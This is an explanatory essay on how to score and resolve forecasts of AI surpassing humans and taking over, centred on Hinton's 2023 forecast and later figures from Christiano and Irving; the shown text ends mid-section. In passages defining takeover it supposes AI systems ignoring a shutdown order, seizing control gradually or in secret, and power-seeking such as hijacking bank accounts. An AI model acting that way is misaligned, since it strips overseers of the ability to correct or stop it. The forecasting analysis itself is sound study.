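# How to check a conditional forecast of AI takeover with a wide time window

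## The forecast and what it means to check it

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In The Asia Business Daily's *[AI New Year Interview] Geoffrey Hinton*, published on 26 December 2023, he gave a 50% chance that AI "will surpass human intelligence within the next 5 to 20 years". He also gave a 50% chance that, if AI did surpass human intelligence, it would seize control from humans.

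To check a forecast like this, somebody has to write down which events would count, the date by which they must happen, and how to score the result.

The first half of Hinton's forecast consists of a threshold event, AI surpassing human intelligence, and a window, the range of dates in which he placed it. The second half is a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given that another happens. If AI passes the threshold, Hinton gives a 50% chance of a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. He attached no date to the takeover, so if AI surpassed human intelligence in 2035, a takeover in either 2036 or 2090 would fit his forecast.

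Multiplying the forecast's two 50% probabilities gives 25%. If the second 50% holds whenever AI surpasses humans, this is the chance that AI surpasses humans within the window and takes over at some later time, perhaps long after 2043. The chance of a takeover by 2043 is therefore at most 25%, while the chance of a takeover at any date is between 25% and 50%, reaching 50% for someone certain that AI will eventually surpass humans.

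The newspaper also printed a second version of the first half, in which AI's reasoning ability overtakes ours "in as little as 5 years, or at most 20 years". Reasoning ability is narrower than intelligence, and "at most" sounds like a firm limit, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of only 50%. The window can be read in several ways, which give quite different probabilities by particular dates.

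### Hinton's other figures

Hinton has given many other probabilities, for several different events. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates his first public figure to 2023 as well, when he gave about 10% for catastrophic consequences of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two other remarks. In April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%, and on another occasion he suggested 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In June 2024 he gave the threshold event alone an even chance within 20 years, without the lower bound of five years, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*.

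The figure most comparable to the 2023 forecast dates from 2025, when he told CBS that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of taking over. He was speaking of AI getting much smarter than people and then taking control, which covers both halves of the 2023 forecast. Those halves together imply at least 25%, so his stated estimate had fallen. It would be rash to read much into the drop, because Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he called the 2025 number a "wild guess" and thought experts could agree only on something between 1% and 99%.

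His latest figures are for extinction. In a BBC interview on 9 September 2026, he said 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, but insisted that nobody knows how to produce a sound one. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was 10 years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In October he told the Guardian that the chance of extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%, as 凤凰网 reported. In November he conceded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was closer than he had ever believed, but *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) records no new probability.

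*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called doom predictions "hurtful" between the September and October interviews. According to 凤凰网, he also said that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that the number had no basis in research. Events cannot have refuted any of the figures above, because none of their deadlines has passed. The complaint about their basis is fair to raise, but scoring a single forecast will not answer it. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something very serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Figures of 10%, 20% and 50% serve equally well as that warning, but they are different forecasts, so a judge has to fix one of them, with its date and event, before scoring.

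### The statements of autumn 2026

Two other researchers gave figures that autumn, and each figure leaves different things open from Hinton's. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, delivered the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The organiser's page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, dates them 9 to 11 November. He opened by calling an AI takeover a "high risk" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would control Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within the three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments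 would step in and that the real risk was therefore lower.

That condition changed in press coverage. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) made the figure conditional on labs failing to take proactive steps. If labs tightened their security but kept developing at full speed, they would meet the condition Christiano stated in Toronto but arguably not the one in EconoTimes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition about speed but dropped the three years and wrote of things ending "disastrously", which is a broader event than takeover. The time span in the near-term warning also varies. Wells and Field both quote Christiano on the next six to 12 months, whereas Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, has six to 18 months from the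 second evening.

Christiano gave his one-year figure as a private citizen, on a podcast published on 16 November. In the transcript, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is a reasonable summary, but his words would fit 6% or 15% just as well.

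He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, the implied chance that takeover follows within the same year once superintelligence arrives is more than 30% (0.10 divided by 0.33). This figure corresponds to Hinton's second 50%, but it has a time limit.

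Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME on 3 October that he saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says he is not claiming precision. He gives a period of two to 10 years for human action to settle the outcome, but the deaths might come later. He is also forecasting that everyone dies, while Christiano is forecasting a takeover. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but allows that people might survive one.

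### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, she is well calibrated at 70%. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and it is only one part of forecasting skill. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

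Scoring rules apply to each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and considers reporting 90% to look decisive:

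| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The expected columns weight the two outcomes by her real belief, 70 to 30, and she does worse by exaggerating under both rules. For the Brier score, if her belief is *p* and her report is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

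Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus considers the simplest rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, our forecaster expects a score of 0.58 if she reports her true belief and 0.66 if she says 90%, and she would expect an even higher score if she claimed certainty.

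The two proper rules diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises her log score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. For forecasts near 50%, like Hinton's, the choice between the rules hardly matters.

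### Why one outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, a log score of −0.69, and zero on Metaculus's Baseline score (a rescaled log score), whether or not the event happens. So once a judge has settled which event and date Hinton meant by his first 50%, the score is known, decades before the outcome.

Many such forecasts together would be easier to check. If someone gave 50% to each of twenty independent events and fifteen or more of them happened, or five or fewer, that would be decent evidence of bad calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see a result that lopsided only about 4% of the time. Hinton's interview contains just two forecasts, and the second applies only if the threshold event happens.

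A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another without refuting either. Suppose Hinton gives an event a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If the event happens, the evidence favours Hinton by five to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to one.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People who call a forecast checkable may mean that a judge can resolve it, that is, say whether the event happened. They may mean that somebody can compute a score from it. Or they may mean that the score would tell us something about the forecaster. A forecast can pass any one of these tests and fail another, as the statements above show once the Brier scores are filled in:

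| Forecast | Probability | Last date | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, threshold event | 50% | December 2043 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The Asia Business Daily |
| Hinton, takeover after the threshold event | 50% | none | 0.25 | never settled | The Asia Business Daily |
| Christiano, takeover within a year | about 10% | November 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 | Patel |
| Christiano, takeover within three years at full speed | about 50% | November 2029 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Wells |
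| Irving, everyone dies | about 50% | none | 0.25 | never settled | Irving |

Christiano's forecast of "high risk" within three years is missing from the table because it has no number. Given an agreed test for takeover, a judge could decide in November 2029 whether one had happened, but couldn't score the forecast without a probability. Irving's forecast has a number but no deadline, so it can never resolve to "no", however long humanity survives. Hinton's takeover forecast also lacks a deadline, and it is void, meaning that it gets no score, if AI never surpasses humans. Christiano's 50/50 forecast would be void if governments forced a slowdown.

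Christiano's one-year figure is the easiest to check because it has a deadline and a rough number, and its score depends on what happens. But we would learn little from the more likely result, a year without a takeover. Suppose a rival gives takeover a 1% chance in the same year, and a reader trusts both forecasters equally. A year without a takeover should raise the reader's confidence in the rival only from 50% to about 52%, because that result was 99% likely on the rival's view and 90% likely on Christiano's. A takeover would favour Christiano by ten to one, though there might be no one left to make the calculation.

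As of December 2026, even the first test of Hinton's own forecast is still ahead, because his window, counted from the interview, runs from December 2028 to December 2043. The threshold event could happen before the window opens. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence before November 2027, more than a year before Hinton's window begins. If it did arrive that early, a judge would have to decide whether it had proved Hinton right or wrong.

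## Turning the time window into dated probabilities

Whether an arrival in 2027 would count for Hinton or against him depends on what he meant by a 50% chance "within the next 5 to 20 years". Year 5 is December 2028 and year 20 is December 2043. His words allow at least four readings:

- On the window reading, half of his probability lies between those two dates. He leaves open how the other half divides among earlier dates, later dates and never.
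- On the deadline reading, AI has a 50% chance of surpassing humans by December 2043, and the "5" only warns that it could happen early.
- On the middle-half reading, the range runs from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used intervals of this kind to chart the forecasts of 352 machine learning researchers.
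- On the median reading, Hinton is unsure of his median date, the date by which he would give the event even odds, and places it somewhere in the range.

| Reading | Chance by December 2028 | Chance by December 2043 | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | unstated, 0% to 50% | 50% plus the chance by December 2028 | at most 50%, less the chance by December 2028 |
| Deadline | unstated, presumably low | 50% | at most 50% |
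| Middle-half | 25% | 75% | at most 25% |
| Median | at most 50% | at least 50% | at most 50% |

The median reading is the loosest, since any forecast that fits one of the other readings also fits this one. A judge can't use it, because a 51% chance by 2043 and a 99% chance by 2043 would both satisfy it. The choice of reading also changes the ceiling on the probability of a takeover by December 2043, which is 25% under the deadline reading and 37.5% under the middle-half reading.

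A forecaster's headline date may be the most likely year rather than the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

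### What Hinton's other statements support

Most of Hinton's other remarks favour the deadline reading. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg the odds were even within 20 years, and he gave no lower bound. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford the same year, quoted in Analytics India Magazine, he gave a 0.5 probability that AI gets smarter than us in the next 20 years and said it would "probably" be much smarter within a hundred. So he put the chance that AI never gets smarter than us below 50%, and some of the probability left over after 20 years belongs to later decades.

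The best evidence about the lower end of the range is a CBS exchange from March 2023, transcribed in the LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. Hinton said general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. Asked whether five years was silly, he said he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out now". This suggests a small but nonzero chance by year 5. It would be an odd way to describe a one-in-four chance, so it counts against the middle-half reading.

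A remark from August 2025 fits the deadline reading less well. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), relaying a Forbes report, quotes him as saying "it could be more than twenty years, or just a few years". That puts some probability on both sides of the range, as the window and middle-half readings do. He also attributed the range of five to twenty years to "most experts", which sounds more like a spread of best guesses than one person's probabilities. But he was speaking 20 months after the interview and may have changed his mind. He had changed it by September 2026, when he told the BBC that the danger was perhaps ten years away or less, so the BBC remark doesn't show what he meant in 2023. The deadline reading, with a small chance before December 2028, still fits best.

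### Cumulative probability, survival and hazard

Even on the deadline reading, Hinton has given only one point on a curve. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by *t* years after the forecast. It can rise or stay level as *t* grows but never fall, and if the forecaster gives some chance to "never", it levels off below 100%. The survival probability, 1 − F(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by then. The hazard is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened so far:

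hazard in the year after *t* = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

One reason to want the whole curve is that it has a value for every date, so it can distinguish an event that happens just after a deadline from one that never happens. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a forecast that an event will happen by 7 July, when it happens on 14 July. A forecaster who gave the event a high probability gets a bad score, though most people would say the forecast was close. Similarly, if AI surpassed humans in January 2044, a forecast with only a December 2043 deadline would resolve to "no", just as if AI had never surpassed them.

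The simplest curve that fits the deadline reading is zero until year 5 and then rises in a straight line to 50% at year 20:

F(t) = 0 up to year 5, and F(t) = (t − 5)/30 from year 5 to year 20

The other 50% covers every later date and "never". Each year in the window gets one thirtieth of the probability, about 3.3 percentage points. The hazard still rises, from 3.3% in the first year to 6.25% in the final year, because the survival probability falls to 16/30 by December 2042, and 1/30 divided by 16/30 is 6.25%.

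Nothing in Hinton's interview picks out a straight line. Three other forecasters could give the same 50% by December 2043 and mean something quite different:

- One thinks the hazard is the same every year from the interview onwards, which works out at 3.4%.
- Another thinks present methods will succeed between December 2028 and December 2031 or not at all, and spreads the 50% evenly over those three years.
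- A third expects slow progress that speeds up, so that the curve follows the cube of the time since year 5.

| Curve | By Dec 2028 | By Dec 2033 | By Dec 2038 | By Dec 2043 | In the year to Dec 2030 | In the year to Dec 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Constant hazard | 16% | 29% | 41% | 50% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Soon or not at all | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 0% |
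| Late and accelerating | 0% | 2% | 15% | 50% | 0.1% | 9.3% |

For the year to December 2030, the highest of these probabilities is about 160 times the lowest. The forecasters also disagree about the chance that success never comes. The forecaster who expects success soon or not at all puts it at 50%. The forecaster who assumes a constant hazard puts it at zero, because the cumulative probability then keeps rising toward 100%, reaching 75% by 2063 and 97% by 2123.

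### Arrival before the window opens

An arrival before year 5 no longer looks like a technicality, as it may have when Hinton gave the interview. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

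That is narrower than surpassing human intelligence. But they also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Hinton's threshold event.

Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI developer Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. With their different methods, they now get dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, all before Hinton's window opens. They warn that they published quickly and that the modelling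 may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

Suppose AI surpasses human intelligence in November 2027. On the window reading, Hinton's forecast covers only arrivals between December 2028 and December 2043, so it resolves to "no". A sceptic who gave that window only 10%, because she expected no such AI this century, would get a Brier score of 0.01, against Hinton's 0.25. She would beat him because AI arrived even sooner than he had suggested, even though she had expected it much later. On the deadline reading, the same arrival resolves the forecast to "yes", and her score would be 0.81.

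Any forecast worded as "between" two dates treats early and late arrivals as the same failure. Wording it as "by" a date avoids this problem, but the curve still needs some probability in the early years. The straight-line curve has none before December 2028, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but an arrival in 2027 would give it a log score of minus infinity. Someone who wouldn't completely rule out arrival within five years should assign a small probability to those years.

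### Three dates and a "never"

The smallest repair is to state the probability of the event by each of three dates, and the probability that it never happens. A forecaster with roughly Hinton's view might write:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI surpasses human intelligence by December 2028 | 5% |
| By December 2035 | 25% |
| By December 2043 | 50% |
| Never | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, not Hinton's. Each dated probability includes the earlier ones, so the probabilities must not fall from one date to the next. The last one plus "never" must not exceed 100%, and here the remaining 40% belongs to dates after 2043. The first and third dates mark the ends of the window, and the middle one shows how the probability rises between them. For December 2035, the forecaster who expects success soon or not at all would say 50%, while the one who expects late, accelerating progress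 would say 5%.

The forecast needs a probability for "never", even though no judge will ever be able to confirm that outcome, because without it readers can't work out how much of the remaining probability belongs to later dates. A 10% chance of "never" leaves a 90% chance that AI surpasses humans at some date. Multiplying that by Hinton's second 50% gives a 45% chance of an eventual takeover, provided the second 50% applies no matter when AI surpasses humans.

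If forecasters leave gaps, analysts have to fill them. In the expert surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this curve always reaches 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks the event may never happen.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the curve can also fit poorly at the points the respondent did give. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve had 99.98%. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve made little difference to the survey's combined results, but it matters a great deal to a judge who is scoring one person. The forecaster should therefore say in advance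 how to fill in the probabilities between the stated dates, and straight lines are good enough for this.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

A question about a point on the curve can fix the probability and ask for the year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("What is the chance by 2043?"). A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way, but when Grace and colleagues tried both versions in their 2016 survey of AI researchers, the wording affected the answers to every question about timing.

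The largest test came in autumn 2023, shortly before Hinton's interview. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Each researcher answered in one format throughout, naming either a year for each given probability or a probability for each given year. They were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who named years, and after 34 years among those who named probabilities.

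In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who had to name a year gave timelines 57% shorter than those given the other wording. When they analysed the wording together with the respondents' backgrounds, only the wording significantly predicted the answer. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the effect also appears among non-experts on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, although it calls the overall evidence modest.

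Adamczewski lists the median answers to the 2023 question before any curve-fitting:

| Asked for a year | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | within 40 years | 50% |

The left half of the table covers both ends of Hinton's range, with a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 20. Nothing shows that he had the survey in mind, but those two points would make a sensible version of the deadline reading. The right half makes scoring him harder, because researchers who were asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, not 50%. Hinton might also have given a lower number if the interviewer had asked him directly about December 2043.

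Nobody knows whether asking for a date or asking for a probability gives more accurate forecasts, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight in their 2023 results. Someone making a single forecast can do better by answering both questions and comparing the answers. A forecaster who names 2043 as the 50% date and then gives a 30% chance by 2043 has to change one of those answers before a judge records either. A judge comparing two forecasters should also check that both answered the same kind of question, because the wording alone could double the time one of them seems to expect.

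## Defining "smarter than humans" and "takeover" so that others can judge them

A December 2043 deadline is little help if two judges can look at the same world on that day and disagree about whether AI has surpassed human intelligence. Decision analysts check for this problem with the clairvoyance test. An event is well defined if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could say whether it will happen without asking what the forecaster meant. "It will rain in Toronto tomorrow" fails because she would have to ask whether a few drops at the edge of the city count. The forecaster could fix this by predicting that the gauge at Toronto's main airport will record at least one millimetre of rain tomorrow.

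Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that forecasting research effectively covers only forecasts that give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events. Nobody has a comparable track record on events as vague as "AI seizes control".

Some definitions pass the test but are still useless to a human judge. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Its definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", for instance a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The clairvoyant could say immediately whether such a collapse would happen, but a human judge would have to wait a million years to confirm it. Good criteria therefore also have to rest on evidence that a judge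 can get in time.

### Competing definitions of the threshold event

The clairvoyant would have to ask many questions before judging the forecast "AI will surpass human intelligence." Does AI have to beat an average adult, the best specialist in each field, or all of humanity working together? Do plumbing and surgery count? Must one system beat people at every task, or can different systems beat them at different tasks? Does a system count if its developer keeps it secret?

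Forecasters have answered these questions in different ways:

| Definition | What AI must do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass four named tests with one system | Open in July |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, solve coding problems and assemble a model car | Open in July |
| Expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met, since it includes physical work |
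| Forecasting Research Institute, "powerful AI" | Beat human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | Depends on who lists the domains |
| AI Futures Project, "Automated Coder" | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Depends on a choice no company has to make |
| AI Futures Project, expert-level AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Still ahead, by the project's own forecasts |

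The first row shows how much a result can depend on whether "AI" means the whole field or a single system. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, in which AI had passed three of the four tests. GPT-3 had solved puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-4 had reached the required mark on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The field as a whole had only a classic Atari video game left, but the question requires one unified system to pass all four tests, and Mollick's tally doesn't identify one that had passed even three.

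In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. A judge who confused the two questions could be off by about three years.

Software is another example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete enormous software projects if the results are easy and cheap to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades, but 90% of the time only on those that would take hours or days. AI may therefore already have passed human programmers on this class of task by a definition that requires 50% reliability, but it would not yet meet a definition that requires 90% reliability or includes work that is hard to check.

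A definition can sound exact and still leave the clairvoyant with questions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" means little until somebody defines "virtually". Another reader, commenting on the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had to ask whether the expert-level definition included visual skills. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes the Automated Coder milestone in terms of what a company would prefer to do, which a judge can't observe. Layoffs would be a poor substitute because, as the first reader pointed out, labour law affects them too. He suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which an accountant could at least look up.

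Forecasters may not distinguish between the definitions. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give the same odds for every occupation until 2116. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) cites a gap of this size as evidence that most disputes about timelines are about definitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The respondents were probably influenced by the wording of the questions as well as their meaning.

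Whether two people disagree can depend on the definition they use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the people most worried about AI gave powerful AI an 88% chance by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Hinton and a sceptic might therefore agree about his first 50% and disagree only about what such an AI could then do.

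Both Metaculus questions ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a takeover forecast used that wording as its condition and an unannounced system took over, the condition would not formally be met, and a judge would have to treat the forecast as void.

### From partial loss of control to extinction

"Takeover" has less agreed content than "smarter than humans", so it helps to start with milder events that somebody has already defined. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and turned their hopes and fears into 75 forecasting questions. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives in some important administrative domain, does significant harm, and meets an inadequate response.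 The resulting question, on "administrative disempowerment", resolves to "yes" if AI systems do at least one of these things in some country by 2030:

- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
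- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or employment for at least a year

The thresholds are high enough to exclude most existing bureaucratic harm. McCaslin and colleagues note that the US No Fly List had 81,000 names in 2016. Three per cent of the US population is about 120 times that number.

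The criteria's numbers are clear, but their link to the expert's fear is weaker. None of the five criteria measures whether the response was adequate or whether humans had lost control. If a government deliberately used AI to enforce a travel ban on 4% of its residents, the outcome would count as a "yes" even though the government remained fully in charge. The criteria also count restrictions for which AI systems are "responsible", and the clairvoyant would have to ask whether that includes cases where an official approves each decision with a click.

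Other questions cover worse outcomes. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) has one on whether an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will kill at least 95% of humanity. For extinction, McCaslin and colleagues require the world's population to fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as "a proximate cause". Put in rough order of severity, the events look like this:

| Event | Main test |
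|---|---|
| Shutdown after power-seeking | By 2050, developers try to disable an AI that cost over $5 million because it has, for example, hacked a system or taken control of a bank account |
| Administrative disempowerment | One of the five thresholds above, by 2030 |
| Mass deaths | By 2050, AI kills over a million people within a year, no human in control intended it, and the world's response barely lowers the risk of a repeat |
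| Perceived control | In 2050, over 60% of people surveyed in the three richest countries say that one AI system has more control over the world than the richest country's government |
| Displacement | AI is the main force shaping the future, and dominates people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023 |
| Near-extinction | An AI catastrophe cuts the population by at least 95% |
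| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain, with AI a proximate cause |

Hinton's takeover is somewhere near displacement, except that it happens against human wishes. A more severe event doesn't have to include the milder ones. An AI might take over without killing anybody. A terrorist might use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, and AI would then be a proximate cause of extinction without having taken over. So Hinton's 50% chance of takeover doesn't imply any particular chance of extinction. The Metaculus community's 2% forecast doesn't directly rebut his, because it answers a
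different question, lbiii's (2024) *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*

### Gradual, human-led and hidden takeovers

A takeover might have no obvious date. Suppose governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems do the work better, until officials no longer understand enough to take the decisions back. Every step is legal and most are popular. The clairvoyant couldn't name the year of the takeover without asking which step counted.

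The displacement question has the same problem. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked whether the question would cover people who defer to AI advisers that really do represent their interests, people who gradually turn themselves into AIs, or people who carefully choose AI successors. The institute acknowledges that not everyone would regard displacement as bad. Another test, which came up in a discussion with Jhrosenberg, one of the project's leaders, is whether the group that appointed the AIs would later think it should have kept control. This is closer to what people fear, but a judge would have to guess at opinions that nobody may have voiced. It is easier to observe whether the systems stop when someone with legal authority over them orders them to, but nobody may ever give that order.

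Hinton spoke of AI seizing control from humans, which suggests that no human ends up in control. A general who stages a coup with obedient AI systems is using them as a weapon to take power from other people. The mass-deaths question excludes such cases by not counting deaths that a human with at least nominal control intended. The definition of takeover that Wells reports from Christiano offers a similar test, because under it even a president would be powerless to stop the AI systems. The general's coup is therefore a human one if he can switch his systems off, but it becomes an AI takeover if he tries and they ignore him.

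If AI systems took over in secret, a clairvoyant would know, but an honest judge with only public evidence would rule that no takeover had happened. "AI systems control the government" and "public evidence shows that AI systems control the government" are therefore different events with different probabilities. A forecaster who gives takeover a 50% chance and thinks one takeover in five would stay hidden should give the second event 40%. A judge can apply only the second wording, which also needs a cut-off date after which new evidence no longer changes the result.

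Causation is hardest to settle when several causes combine. If AI-written disinformation helps to start a nuclear war between human governments, people could argue indefinitely over whether AI was a proximate cause of the deaths. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. This test helps when there is a single cause, but not when either of two causes would have been enough. Manifold, a site where users write and judge their own prediction questions, has a market on which organisation's AI will wipe out humanity. If several systems do it jointly, the market's rules count every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor. But if either of two systems would have killed everyone without the other's help, neither was necessary. A takeover forecast doesn't have to establish which company was to blame, so it can avoid this problem by treating all AI systems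 as one group.

### Who decides, and what happens when nobody can

The simplest way to settle a question is to check a named source, such as the airport's rain gauge, but sources can fail. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, and an expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand. The expert annulled three, leaving them with no answer and no score. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the figures for the other two.

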